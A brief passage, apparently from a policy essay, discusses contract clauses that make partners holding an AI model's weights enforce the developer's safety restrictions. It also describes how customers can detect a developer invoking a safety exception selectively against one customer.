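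The clause also has to bind everyone who can run the model. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require partners that hold a model's weights to carry out the developer's safety restrictions. Otherwise, a cloud platform could keep selling a model after its developer had withdrawn it.

A developer that invokes the safety exception against one customer while selling the same model to others may be misusing it, and customers can check for this themselves. A real fault in a model usually affects everyone who has it, so the developer should have to explain why it treated one customer differently.
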